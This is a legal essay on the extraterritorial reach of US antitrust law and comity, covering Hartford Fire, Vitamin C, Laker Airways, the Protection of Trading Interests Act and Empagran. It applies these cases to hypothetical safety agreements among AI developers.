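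The trial judge dismissed Timberlane's case in 1983, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal the next year. Honduran law let competitors divide markets and restrict output, and the court counted the conflict with that policy as a reason not to apply American law. This was about as favourable as American law ever became to companies acting with a foreign government's approval.

The Third Circuit's *Mannington Mills, Inc. v. Congoleum Corporation* (1979) extended the list to ten factors. Both companies were American flooring makers. Mannington accused Congoleum of lying to patent offices to obtain patents on embossed vinyl flooring in 26 countries, then using them to shut out American rivals. The court accepted that the Sherman Act reached this conduct but told the trial judge to weigh comity before going further. The factors it added included whether the plaintiff could get a remedy abroad,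 whether the lawsuit might damage foreign relations, and whether Americans would accept a similar order from a foreign court.

Another addition was the risk of putting a company under contradictory orders, as had already happened to the British chemicals company ICI. In 1952 an American court ordered ICI to give up patents it had received from DuPont. ICI had promised exclusive licences under those patents to another British firm, British Nylon Spinners, and an English court forbade ICI to give up the patents.

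The Third Circuit expected its ten factors to produce different answers for different countries, which meant 260 assessments across the 26 countries involved. One of the three judges, Arlin Adams, agreed that the suit should continue but saw no need for most of this analysis. He thought comity mattered only when foreign law required conduct that the Sherman Act forbids, and no country had required Congoleum to deceive its patent office. The federal appeals court in Washington also refused to balance US and foreign interests, in *Laker Airways* (1984), so by the late 1980s whether a court would do so depended on where the plaintiff sued.

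Even the courts that balanced interests did not treat foreign approval as a complete defence. They recognised a separate defence of *foreign compulsion* for companies that a foreign government had ordered to act as they did. The Third Circuit held that "mere approval" was not enough, and that the defence failed if the company could lawfully have refused. A New York court had made the same distinction in 1962 in a case about Swiss watchmakers, whose private agreements the Swiss government recognised but did not require. Balancing still gave approval some weight, which the Supreme Court largely removed in 1993.

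### The London reinsurers

American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance to cover lawsuits by people they injure. Until the 1980s the standard policy covered any accident during the policy period, however long afterwards the victim claimed. Some large insurers disliked this because they could never be sure that an old policy would bring no more claims. They preferred "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims that arrive during the policy period. They also wanted to exclude accidents before a set date, drop cover for pollution, and count the cost of defending lawsuits towards the policy limit.

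An insurer could not easily make these changes alone. Most of the industry used standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, an association of about 1,400 insurers that also supplied the statistics needed to price policies. When the association adopted new forms without most of the changes, the dissatisfied insurers allegedly turned to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), many of them in London. According to the complaints, American and London reinsurers told the association that they would not provide reinsurance unless it changed the forms. The association agreed to the changes on pollution and the cut-off date, then withdrew its support for the old form, so most members could no longer use it.

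Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Three of the claims in California's complaint concerned only London companies. The companies had allegedly agreed to refuse reinsurance to American insurers that would not switch to claims-made policies, to exclude pollution from reinsurance of North American risks, and to impose a similar exclusion when they reinsured one another. California said pollution cover had become almost unobtainable in the state as a result.

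The trial judge, William Schwarzer, applied the *Timberlane* factors and dismissed the three claims because nothing outweighed the conflict with English law and policy. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reinstated the claims. It accepted that there was a conflict with a long-standing British policy, but thought every other factor favoured letting the claims proceed.

Before the Supreme Court, the reinsurers argued that Parliament had set up a comprehensive system for regulating the London market and that their conduct was consistent with it. The British government filed a brief supporting them and asked the Court to balance the two countries' interests. Canada also supported the reinsurers, but argued that the country where the conduct took place should prevail without any balancing. The states replied that English law had not compelled anyone to join these agreements.

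### Souter's question: could the reinsurers obey both laws?

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the reinsurers by five votes to four. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority on this issue, began with the effects test, under which the Sherman Act applies to foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. The complaints alleged such conduct, and on a motion to dismiss the Court had to assume the allegations were true. The reinsurers' lawyer had also conceded at the hearing that there was a minimal basis for jurisdiction, and argued only that the Court should decline to exercise it out of respect for Britain.

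Souter assumed, without deciding, that an American court may decline jurisdiction in an antitrust case on grounds of comity. He concluded that the reinsurers would lose anyway, because the "only substantial question" was whether American and British law were in true conflict. The phrase "true conflict" came from Justice Harry Blackmun's separate opinion in a 1987 case about obtaining evidence from France.

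The British government had shown that the agreements were lawful in London, but Souter held that showing this "is not to state a conflict". He relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law* (1987), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements courts often follow but do not have to. According to its comments, American antitrust law can apply to conduct that is lawful where it occurs, even if the foreign state has a strong policy of encouraging it. There is no conflict if a company subject to both countries' laws can comply with both.

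British law allowed the reinsurers to agree on terms, but also allowed each to set its own. A London company that ignored the others and went on reinsuring pollution risks would have broken neither British nor American law. The reinsurers did not claim otherwise. Souter therefore saw no conflict and no need to consider anything else, such as the defendants' nationality or where they had met.

Souter's test was narrower than the one the American government had proposed. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, also supported the states, but would have recognised a conflict if a foreign government had directed the conduct or if refraining from it would have frustrated that government's clear policies. Souter left out the second alternative, which companies acting with official permission might sometimes have satisfied.

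### Scalia's question: was it reasonable to apply American law?

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood comity. In his view it bore on what Congress had meant the Sherman Act to cover, not on whether a court should decline a case it had power to hear. Courts presume that Congress does not intend its statutes to exceed the limits of international law, and Scalia took those limits from section 403 of the same Restatement. Under that section a state should not apply its law to a person or activity connected with another state if doing so would be unreasonable.

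Judges are reluctant to turn away a case within their jurisdiction, as Scalia observed, so treating comity as a reason to do so extends the reach of American law. If comity instead helps define the offence, a judge has to consider it to decide whether anyone has broken the law.

Section 403 lists eight factors and allows for others. Scalia relied on five of them and concluded that they had rarely pointed more clearly against applying American law. The facts, however, give each side something under every heading:

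| What section 403 asks | Facts favouring Britain | Facts favouring the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the conduct take place, and where was its effect? | The reinsurers acted mainly in London | They aimed at the American market and allegedly changed it |
| Whom does the law govern or protect? | The defendants were British companies and subjects | The policyholders were American |
| How important is the rule to the United States? | Congress had largely exempted insurance from the Sherman Act | The exemption covered only business that American states regulated, and did not cover boycotts |
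| How strong is the other country's interest? | Britain had a comprehensive regulatory system and defended it in court | Britain did not require these agreements |
| How likely is a conflict? | Britain allowed what American law would punish | The reinsurers could obey both |

Scalia's opinion is strongest on the left-hand side of this table. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023), by a former clerk of Justice Blackmun who worked on the case, points out that Scalia got there by quoting only part of the first two factors in section 403. He quoted the parts that favoured Britain, which concern where an activity takes place and whom the regulation restricts. He omitted the parts that favoured the United States, which concern where the activity has a substantial effect and whom the regulation protects.

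On the same facts, Schwarzer used balancing to dismiss the claims, the Ninth Circuit used it to keep them, and Scalia used it to argue for dismissal. Their lists of factors were nearly identical, but none specified how much weight each factor should get, and the judges weighed them differently. A company deciding whether to join an agreement would have learned little from any of the three opinions.

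Scalia did have a good textual objection. Souter had taken the idea that there is no conflict if a company can obey both laws from a comment on a later part of section 403. That part applies only after both states have passed the test of reasonableness, which Souter had skipped. He replied in a footnote that conflict in this sense was the only substantial issue "whatever the order of cart and horse", but that does not really answer the objection. The Restatement was not a neutral authority in the case, however, because Andreas Lowenfeld, who had drafted section 403, was on the reinsurers' legal team. He acknowledged this when he later wrote about the case in *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe*.

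Scalia's method is also open to a historical objection. The journal article *Supreme Court and International Law: The Demise of Restatement Section 403* argues that the customary law of nations had never limited American jurisdiction as sharply as section 403 suggested. If so, Congress had no such limit to respect when it passed the Sherman Act. The US State Department's legal adviser was among those who had disputed the section's account of international law before the case began.

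The reinsurers never had a trial. The parties settled in 1994, so no court decided whether the alleged agreements existed or broke the law.

### Is a true conflict the only route to comity?

Souter wrote that the Court had no need "in this litigation" to address other considerations, and lawyers have argued about those words ever since. They could mean that comity is unavailable without a true conflict, or only that conflict was the reinsurers' one serious argument, in which case another defendant might succeed on other grounds.

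Appeals courts have disagreed about how much room *Hartford Fire* leaves for comity. In *United States v. Nippon Paper* (1997), the First Circuit allowed a criminal prosecution of a Japanese company for fixing the price of fax paper at meetings in Japan. It read *Hartford Fire* as allowing comity only where foreign law requires a violation of US law or makes it impossible to obey both laws. A year earlier, in *Metro Industries v. Sammi*, a case about Korean kitchenware, the Ninth Circuit had accepted that a foreign government's encouragement no longer amounts to a conflict, but held that the seven *Timberlane* factors otherwise still applied.

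In a case about Chinese vitamin C exporters, the Second Circuit (2021) combined the two approaches by looking first for a true conflict and then balancing it against other considerations. The Transnational Litigation Blog rejects this and reads *Hartford Fire* as recognising only the old defence of foreign compulsion. To use that defence, a company would have to show that it was likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign government and that it had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

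Permission alone creates no true conflict on any of these readings. Under the Ninth Circuit's version, a defendant can still point to other factors, such as its nationality or where it acted, which could help a London reinsurer or a Korean manufacturer. They would be little help to an American AI developer with its engineers in California and millions of American subscribers, because almost every factor other than foreign policy would favour applying American law.

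The American Law Institute has given up the test that Scalia endorsed. Its *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018 found that state practice does not support a duty under international law to balance interests case by case. It kept a narrower principle, under which courts interpret American statutes reasonably in light of other countries' interests. The Supreme Court had already called case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable" in *Empagran* (2004), another antitrust case. Scalia had also turned against it, writing in a 2005 case about cruise ships that adjusting a statute's reach one case at a time was a recipe for endless litigation.

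Comity still ends some antitrust cases. The National Hockey League and the Canadian Hockey League had an agreement that allegedly divided North America's junior players among three exclusive territories, each covering parts of the US and Canada. Players sued in a federal court in Washington State. Under a statute that limits claims about foreign commerce, the court dismissed the claims of players whom Canadian teams had recruited in Canada. It dismissed all the other claims on comity grounds, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Ninth Circuit to Apply Sherman Act to Transnational Market Division*.

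Those other claims came from players whom the teams had recruited in the United States or who had played for American teams. Unless Canadian law required the territories, the ruling is hard to reconcile with the First Circuit's reading of *Hartford Fire*. The players appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the institute, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, filed a brief supporting them. The appeal matters to AI developers because the same court would hear any appeal in *Buist*.

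### The case for respecting permission

A government can choose to permit conduct as a matter of policy. Britain supervised its reinsurers and chose not to forbid agreements of this kind, and its government cared enough about that choice to defend it in Washington. The majority gave the choice no weight, though it would have taken seriously a British order to make the same agreements. American courts therefore show more respect for a foreign government's policy when that policy requires conduct than when it merely permits it. Scalia called the majority's proposition "breathtakingly broad" and predicted sharp and unnecessary conflict with America's closest trading partners.

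In effect, companies must follow the strictest law. If one country permits an agreement and another prohibits it, they can obey both by not making it. This is true however carefully the permitting country weighed its decision. British ministers might spend months studying the danger from a new kind of model, conclude that developers should be free to pause together, and exclude the agreement from the Chapter I prohibition. An American court applying *Hartford Fire* strictly would treat the exclusion no differently than if Parliament had never considered the subject.

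Defenders of the test can reply that almost everything a company does is lawful somewhere. If permission were a defence, a country could shelter a cartel whose victims all lived elsewhere, and it would have an incentive to, because its own companies would collect the profits. A court could try to distinguish deliberate policies from mere silence, but governments asked to help their own companies could easily describe silence as policy. The true-conflict test avoids that inquiry. The burden on companies is also small, because they lose only an opportunity that foreign law had left open to them.

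This reply is convincing for the reinsurers, who targeted American customers and whose government had no obvious interest in whether a California factory could insure against pollution. It is weaker for a safety agreement, because Americans would share in the protection if the danger were real, and the government permitting the agreement would not simply be enriching its own industry at their expense. But someone would still have to decide whether the protection was worth the lost competition. *Professional Engineers* bars American judges from making that decision for a domestic agreement, and it would be odd if a British order required them to make it for a foreign one.

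The American agencies have more freedom. Under their 2017 guidelines on international enforcement, the Justice Department and the FTC consider a foreign government's stated policies even if its law does not conflict with US law, so permission from London or Brussels might persuade them not to sue. That permission would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

This gives developers a reason to ask a foreign government for an order instead of permission. The Supreme Court dealt with that tactic in *United States v. Sisal Sales* (1927). American banks had helped to set up a monopoly over sisal, a Mexican fibre used to make rope, and had solicited favourable legislation from Mexican officials. The Court held that the legislation did not protect them.

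## Vitamin C and Laker Airways: when a foreign government requires or forbids

A government that wants to shield companies from American antitrust law can do more than permit their conduct. It can require the conduct that the plaintiffs complain of, as China said it had done with its vitamin C exporters, or forbid companies to comply with the American proceedings, as Britain did after Laker Airways collapsed. The Chinese exporters won after 16 years. Britain's order did not stop the American lawsuit, and the British government had more success with the White House than with American judges.

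### What China said it had required

In 2005 American buyers of vitamin C, including Animal Science Products, a Texas maker of livestock supplements, sued Chinese manufacturers that supplied much of the world market. The buyers accused the manufacturers of agreeing since December 2001 to raise export prices and restrict supply. The manufacturers' main defence was that Chinese law required them to do so.

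China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in a brief to the trial court, an unusual step for the Chinese government at the time. The Ministry described a system run by an industry chamber under its authority. Exporters agreed on minimum prices through the chamber and sent it their contracts. The chamber stamped the contracts that met the minimum, and customs officers would not let a shipment leave without the stamp. The system was partly meant to keep other countries from imposing anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that exporters sell too cheaply.

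The buyers had good reasons to doubt this account. The Ministry had not identified a written rule expressly telling companies to fix prices. The chamber's website had described a voluntary agreement, reached without government intervention. China had also told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it gave up managing vitamin C exports at the end of 2001, about when the alleged cartel began. The Ministry answered that Chinese regulators used "self-discipline" to mean compulsory coordination under official supervision.

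In a WTO dispute over raw materials that began in 2009, American trade officials cited the Ministry's vitamin C brief as evidence that China imposed minimum export prices.

The trial court agreed with the buyers about what Chinese law required, and in March 2013 a Brooklyn jury put their losses at about $54 million. The other manufacturers had settled by then, leaving only Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its parent company as defendants. The court trebled the damages and subtracted the settlements. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion-Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) gives the result as $148 million, which other accounts round down to $147 million.

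The exporters appealed, and in September 2016 the Second Circuit, in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2016), vacated the judgment and ruled that the trial court should have dismissed the case at the start. It held that when a foreign government takes part in a case directly and gives sworn evidence about its own law, American courts should defer to that evidence if it is reasonable in the circumstances, as Howe explained in *Respectful consideration but not deference required on foreign law questions* (2018). Once the court had accepted the Ministry's account of Chinese law, a true conflict followed almost automatically.

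### How an American court finds out what foreign law says

American courts once treated foreign law as a fact that the parties had to prove. Since 1966 a federal rule has made it a question of law for the judge, who may consult any relevant material, including expert testimony and documents that neither side submitted. The rule does not specify how much weight to give a foreign government's explanation of its own law.

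The Supreme Court took up that question alone in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018). China thought the case important enough to send a lawyer to argue it in person, while the US government argued on the buyers' side, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for all nine justices that a court owes a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but does not have to accept it. How much weight the statement deserves depends on several things:

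- how clear and thorough it is, and what legal authority it cites
- the context in which the government made it, and for what purpose
- how transparent the country's legal system is
- the role and authority of the official or body that made it
- whether it is consistent with what the government has said before

The Second Circuit had focused on the Ministry's brief and did not consider much of the other evidence, including China's statement to the WTO. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the Second Circuit to consider all the evidence.

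The rule the Court rejected has some merit. A government probably knows its own law better than a US judge working from translations. In a country where officials have wide discretion, a ministry's unwritten instruction may bind companies as firmly as a statute, and a judge looking for a written rule could miss it. The exporters could also point to *United States v. Pink* (1942), in which the Supreme Court had treated a Soviet official's declaration about a nationalisation decree as conclusive.

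Ginsburg distinguished *Pink* because the US government had obtained that declaration through diplomatic channels and nothing suggested that it was inconsistent with earlier Soviet statements. She also noted that the United States does not expect foreign courts to treat its own explanations of American law as binding. A more practical objection is that conclusive deference would let any government protect its companies from liability simply by writing a letter. The government could write it after the cartel had ended, when it knew what the defendants needed it to say.

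### The 2021 dismissal

The Supreme Court did not decide what Chinese law had required, and on 10 August 2021 the Second Circuit again ruled for the exporters, this time by two votes to one. Judge William Nardini, writing for the majority, examined the Chinese regulations, the Ministry's statements and the buyers' evidence, and concluded that Chinese law had obliged the companies to coordinate their export prices and volumes. The Sherman Act forbade this coordination, so the companies could not have obeyed both laws.

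The buyers had pointed to the lack of evidence that China would have punished a company for competing. Many trial courts had required proof that a defendant risked sanctions, but the Second Circuit did not. Jones Day expected foreign defendants to welcome that change. A legal duty exists even if nobody enforces it, and judges can read a regulation more easily than they can predict what officials would have done. But if companies ignored a supposed duty for years and officials did nothing, the duty may never have existed.

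With a true conflict established, the majority turned to the other comity factors, drawn from *Mannington Mills* and *Timberlane*. Some of them favoured the buyers, who were American, had suffered real losses and had little prospect of a remedy in China. Against this, the majority counted the following:

- The defendants were Chinese companies, and they had reached their agreements in China.
- They sold to the whole world and had not singled out American buyers, though harm to those buyers was foreseeable.
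- The price controls were part of China's move from a planned economy to a market one.
- American orders would be hard to enforce in China.
- The Chinese government had protested through diplomatic channels as well as in court.

The majority thought American officials could better pursue the buyers' complaint through diplomacy and trade negotiations. It ordered the trial court to dismiss the case for good, and did not need to decide whether the separate defence of foreign compulsion would have protected the exporters. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

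Judge Richard Wesley dissented because he thought the evidence showed that the exporters had a choice and that Chinese law had not required what they did. He also thought the majority had given the Ministry's word more weight than the Supreme Court's decision allowed. The dissent is persuasive on the facts. China's statement to the WTO directly contradicted the Ministry's account, and the companies stood to gain from higher prices whether or not anyone ordered them. The law review article *Divined Comity* finds legal and policy failings in the ruling and suggests that courts ask the executive branch for its views on whether there is a true conflict.

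The decision binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A judge hearing *Buist* in California could choose to follow it, but most of the factors that helped the Chinese exporters would count against American developers.

### Laker's lawsuit and the injunctions

Laker Airways, a British company, began flying between London and New York in 1977 at about a third of its rivals' fares. At its height it carried one in seven scheduled passengers between the United States and England. It went into liquidation in February 1982. Its liquidator sued, alleging that members of the International Air Transport Association, through which airlines set fares for governments to approve, had conspired to drive Laker out with predatory prices. In October 1981 Pan American, TWA and British Airways cut the price of their full service to match Laker's basic one. Other airlines then allegedly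 pressed Laker's lenders to withdraw a rescue loan. In *Laker Airways Ltd. v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines* (1984), the D.C. Circuit accepted these claims only for the purposes of the appeal. It noted that Laker was also in trouble because it earned much of its revenue in pounds and owed mostly dollars, and the pound fell sharply in 1981.

The liquidator sued in Washington for $350 million in damages and $700 million in punitive damages, according to a case note by i-law, a legal publisher. Several defendants responded by asking English judges for an *antisuit injunction*, an order that forbids a party from pursuing a case in another country. For the next year and a half, courts in both countries issued orders against the parties.

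| Date | Washington | London |
|---|---|---|
| November 1982 | Laker sues four American companies and four European airlines | Midland Bank, which had taken part in the failed refinancing, obtains an order against being sued in America |
| January 1983 | Judge Harold Greene temporarily stops the American defendants from going to the English courts | The four European airlines ask the High Court to stop Laker's suit, and it issues a temporary order |
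| February–March 1983 | Laker sues the Dutch airline KLM and the Belgian airline Sabena, and Greene extends his ban to them | The High Court temporarily forbids Laker to take further steps against the two British airlines |
| May 1983 | Greene refuses to dismiss the case in favour of another country's courts | The High Court decides that Laker may continue against the British airlines |
| June–July 1983 | | The government forbids compliance with the American case, and the Court of Appeal stops Laker from suing the British airlines |
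| March 1984 | The D.C. Circuit upholds Greene's order | |
| July 1984 | | The House of Lords lifts the ban on Laker's suit |

The British government's order of 27 June 1983 changed the English litigation. In May, Justice Parker had found that applying American antitrust law to airlines that did business in America did not affront British sovereignty. But he had added that the outcome might change if ministers found that the case damaged British trading interests. Five weeks later ministers made that finding. They forbade anyone carrying on business in the United Kingdom, other than the designated American airlines, to comply with American antitrust measures concerning the British airlines' transatlantic services. The ban extended to commercial documents, so the British airlines could not use the records they held in Britain to defend themselves. The Court of Appeal held that the government's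 ban had made the American case "wholly untriable" and ordered Laker to stop pursuing it.

### Why the D.C. Circuit would not balance interests

KLM and Sabena asked the D.C. Circuit to let them join the proceedings in England, and it refused by two votes to one. Judge Malcolm Wilkey accepted that the United States and Britain both had a legitimate claim to regulate the affair. Laker and two of the defendants were British, but most of the passengers on the route and, as far as the court could tell, Laker's main creditors were American. In such cases each country's courts usually let the other country's case proceed. Wilkey thought that rule did not help the airlines, because they wanted an English judge to end the American trial rather than hold a parallel one.

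He was blunter about the British government. The ministers' order had come seven months after the lawsuit began, and they later interpreted it to cover even commercial information held in the United States. That hampered Laker's claims against American companies in which Britain had no obvious interest. Wilkey argued that if every country with a large airline did the same, airlines could never be sure of their obligations anywhere and no court could resolve a dispute about them.

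The airlines also wanted the court to weigh American interests against British ones, as the Ninth and Third Circuits then did. Congress had made private suits for triple damages a main way of enforcing antitrust law, and Parliament had legislated to frustrate them. Wilkey declined, reasoning that an American judge who ranked one policy above the other would be making a political choice without a legal standard, and would be unlikely to seem neutral to the British. He left any compromise to the two governments. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented because he thought comity weighed against the injunction, and he would have sent the case back for the trial judge to consider a narrower one, according to *Laker Airways Limited v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines* (1984), a note on the case published by the American Society of International Law.

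Wilkey's approach looks harsh beside the vitamin C ruling, since the British airlines could not obey both the American court and their own government, but Britain and China had regulated different things. China said it had told its exporters how to behave before and during the conduct at issue. Britain had never told its airlines to destroy Laker, and its order covered only what they did after they were sued, so it did not address whether they should have conspired. If a court gave way to such an order, any foreign government could block a pending case.

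### The House of Lords and the White House

The deadlock eased in July 1984, when the House of Lords (1984), then Britain's highest court, lifted the injunction against Laker. It held that ministers had been entitled to make their order, but that the order did not make Laker's suit unjust. English law gave Laker no comparable claim, so stopping the American case would have left Laker nowhere to bring its claim. The British airlines had chosen to do business in the United States, so they had little ground to object to being subject to its law.

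Unlike the airlines, Midland Bank persuaded the Court of Appeal in 1985 to stop Laker from suing it in the United States, largely because the bank's dealings with Laker had taken place in England under English law. Most AI developers would be in the airlines' position, since they sell directly to American customers.

The Justice Department had meanwhile been conducting a criminal investigation into North Atlantic fares. The British government objected strongly, and in November 1984 President Ronald Reagan ordered the Department to close the investigation, citing foreign policy. Comity is most effective in this form, when the executive drops a case without involving a court, but Reagan could not stop the private suit by Laker's liquidator. That suit continued until the airlines and other defendants settled it in 1985 for tens of millions of dollars. British Airways was especially keen to settle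 because the British government wanted to privatise it.

### What the 1980 Act allows

The law behind the British order is a *blocking statute*, which lets a state forbid its companies to comply with foreign legal measures. Britain had passed a narrower one in 1964 to resist American regulation of shipping contracts, though it seems to have been little used, according to i-law. American antitrust cases against an international uranium cartel and against shipping lines then persuaded ministers that they needed a stronger law. John Nott, the trade secretary, introduced the new bill in October 1979 and it became law the following March, according to the Department of Trade's *Protection of Trading Interests Bill Receives Royal Assent* (1980).

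The UK's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* lets ministers forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with a foreign measure that regulates international trade. The measure must apply to things those people do outside the foreign country, and it must damage or threaten British trading interests. Ministers can also forbid people to hand over documents or information to a foreign court or authority, for example where the demand infringes British sovereignty or is a fishing expedition. Anyone who knowingly disobeys faces a fine.

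The Act also bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages. A company that has already paid such a judgment can sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeds compensation, which lawyers call a *clawback*. If an American court put a plaintiff's losses at $30 million and awarded $90 million, a British company that paid the whole sum could claim back $60 million. If it had paid only half, it could claim back $30 million, because the Act would treat two-thirds of any payment as excess. A clawback is most useful if the plaintiff has assets in Britain to seize.

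The whole Act came into force when it passed, and the UK Parliament's official version listed no outstanding changes in June 2024. Governments have used the power to forbid compliance sparingly. There appear to have been three occasions, all involving the United States:

- in 1982, against export controls meant to hinder a Soviet gas pipeline
- in 1983, against the Laker proceedings
- in 1992, against rules extending the American embargo on Cuba

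Clawback claims are also rare. One arose from a software dispute between SAS, an American company, and its British rival World Programming. A North Carolina court trebled the damages against World Programming to $79 million, and the English High Court refused to enforce the judgment in 2018. But when World Programming tried to claw back money that SAS had already collected, the North Carolina court ordered it not to, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2020. A company that does business in America may therefore find a clawback claim too risky to bring.

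An American AI developer would get even less from the Act. A company with its principal place of business in the United States cannot use the clawback against an American judgment, and a foreign company commits no offence by disobeying a British direction outside the United Kingdom. A developer in California could therefore ignore ministers and comply with the American court without breaking British law, so there would be no true conflict. Its British subsidiary would be at greater risk of committing an offence. The bar on enforcing triple damages protects an American company's assets in Britain, but plaintiffs could still collect from its ample assets in the United States.

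Other blocking statutes offer little more protection. The EU's 1996 statute forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it lists no antitrust laws. France restricts the export of evidence for foreign lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that such a law does not prevent an American judge from ordering a company to produce documents, though the judge should consider the foreign state's interests.

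### How a government can turn permission into an obligation

A government that wants its approval of a safety agreement to carry weight in an American court would do best to require the conduct, as China said it had in Vitamin C, and to document the requirement better. It would need a binding legal instrument that was addressed to the developers and in force before they acted. The Second Circuit no longer requires proof that the government would punish disobedience, but a penalty would still help, because other courts may look for one and it makes the obligation more credible.

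The government would also have to be consistent in saying that it required the pause. Under *Animal Science*, if a minister told Parliament that developers had "volunteered" to pause, plaintiffs in an American antitrust case could use the statement as strong evidence that the government had not required it. This is a realistic risk because governments have usually presented AI safety commitments as voluntary, including those that Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in 2024. Officials like the word "voluntary" because it suggests cooperation and avoids a fight over legal powers.

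What the government orders matters more than how firmly it orders it. If Britain ordered each developer separately to stop training runs above a certain size, the developers would have made no agreement, so there would be no conflict with the Sherman Act and they would not need one as a defense. A true conflict arises only if the government orders them to do something together that American law forbids, such as negotiating a common limit or exchanging their training schedules. On the majority's reading, Chinese law produced a conflict because it required the exporters to coordinate.

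Separate orders are therefore safer than a compulsory agreement, and a government should require joint action only where safety depends on it. Sharing a newly discovered way to defeat a model's safeguards might qualify, but a common limit on training probably would not, because a regulator can set the limit itself. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a limited power of this kind. The Commission can require an individual developer to restrict a dangerous model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, but it cannot use this power to stop training in California.

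A government order protects companies only for the conduct it requires. If ministers required a three-month pause in Britain and the developers agreed to pause worldwide for six months, the extra three months and everything outside Britain would still be voluntary. Ministers could try to protect the rest of the agreement by ordering the companies to stop training everywhere, but they would then be regulating data centres in Texas from London, which is much the same kind of overreach that Britain passed the 1980 Act to resist.

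## Empagran: which foreign harms a US court will hear

A worldwide agreement to slow AI development would affect customers in every country, and triple damages would give them all a reason to sue in the United States, but most customers abroad cannot. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 limits American antitrust law mainly to harm in American markets, and in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004) the Supreme Court relied on comity to read the Act strictly. Both *Empagran* and the case against the Chinese exporters involved vitamin cartels, but the *Empagran* cartel was older, its leading members were European, and no government had told them to fix prices.

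### The 1982 Act in three steps

Congress wanted a uniform test for how far the Sherman Act reaches abroad, because courts had developed several. It also wanted American exporters to know that they could cooperate in foreign markets. The text, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024), is dense, but a court can take it in three steps:

1. The Sherman Act does not apply to conduct involving trade with foreign nations. This exclusion leaves out import trade, which the Sherman Act still covers.
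2. The Sherman Act applies after all if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports, or on the business of an American exporter.
3. That effect must also be what "gives rise to" a claim under the Sherman Act.

In an example from the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Seagate Technology v. NHK Spring* (2026), Japanese carmakers that fix prices in Japan and ship the cars to America are in import trade, so the 1982 Act does not protect them. But American companies may make any arrangement that harms only foreigners, "however anticompetitive", the Supreme Court said in *Empagran*. Four American AI developers that agreed to keep a new model out of Europe, while competing freely at home, would probably not break the Sherman Act, so their European customers would have to rely on European law.

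The third step causes most of the difficulty. A cartel that raises prices in both Chicago and Quito clearly has an effect in the United States, but it is less clear whether a buyer in Quito can sue in a US court.

### The vitamin cartel and the foreign buyers

During the 1990s Roche, BASF and other manufacturers fixed the prices of bulk vitamins and divided up the world market. Customers overpaid by about $7 billion, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog. In 1999 Roche and BASF agreed to pay US criminal fines of $500 million and $225 million. In 2001 the European Commission fined eight companies a total of €855 million.

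Buyers brought a class action in the federal court in Washington. The American buyers pursued their claims separately, which left companies from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama, including an Australian pig farm, as Hogan Lovells noted. Because these companies had bought their vitamins entirely outside the United States, the trial judge dismissed their claims, but the D.C. Circuit reinstated them in 2003. The 1982 Act requires the American effect to give rise to "a claim", and the D.C. Circuit thought this could be anyone's claim. Since American buyers had overpaid and could sue, foreign buyers could too. The court also thought that allowing foreign buyers to sue would deter cartels, which might otherwise cover their American losses with profits made elsewhere.

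Foreign governments had been fairly receptive to American cartel enforcement until then, according to *National Courts, Global Cartels*, a journal article about the case. Germany, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and others now objected in briefs to the Supreme Court. The Government of Canada's *Amicus Brief* argued that triple damages would override Canada's own decision that victims should recover their actual loss. Germany did not want foreign buyers to sue German companies for triple damages over sales that had nothing to do with American commerce. Japan objected to interference with how it regulated its own market.

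The governments also worried about leniency programmes, like the one that spared Daimler a fine for reporting the diesel cartel. A company deciding whether to confess in Berlin or Ottawa has to think about the lawsuits that will follow. If customers from every country could sue in America for three times their losses, the company might do better to keep quiet. The Justice Department feared for its own leniency programme and supported the vitamin companies.

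### Breyer's use of comity

The Supreme Court held without dissent in *F. Hoffman-La Roche Ltd. et al. v. Empagran S. A. et al* (2004) that the Sherman Act does not cover a claim based solely on foreign harm if that harm is independent of any harm in the United States. Under this holding, set out in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, "a claim" means the plaintiff's own claim.

Breyer relied on the rule that courts should read an ambiguous statute in a way that avoids unreasonable interference with another country's authority. American law often interferes with foreign policies when it punishes conduct abroad, but that is reasonable if the purpose is to repair harm to Americans. That justification doesn't apply when the harm is foreign and independent of any harm in the United States, yet the interference is just as great. Breyer asked why American law should supplant the decisions of Canada,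 Britain or Japan about how best to protect their own customers.

The history of the Act supported the same conclusion. The Court found no earlier case that had clearly allowed such a suit, and Congress had passed the Act to clarify or limit the reach of the Sherman Act, not to extend it. Breyer was willing to assume that the foreign buyers had the more natural reading of the wording, but it was enough that the other reading was possible. The argument about deterrence did not persuade him either, because the enforcement agencies' experience suggested that such suits would discourage confessions, and the Court could not tell which effect was larger.

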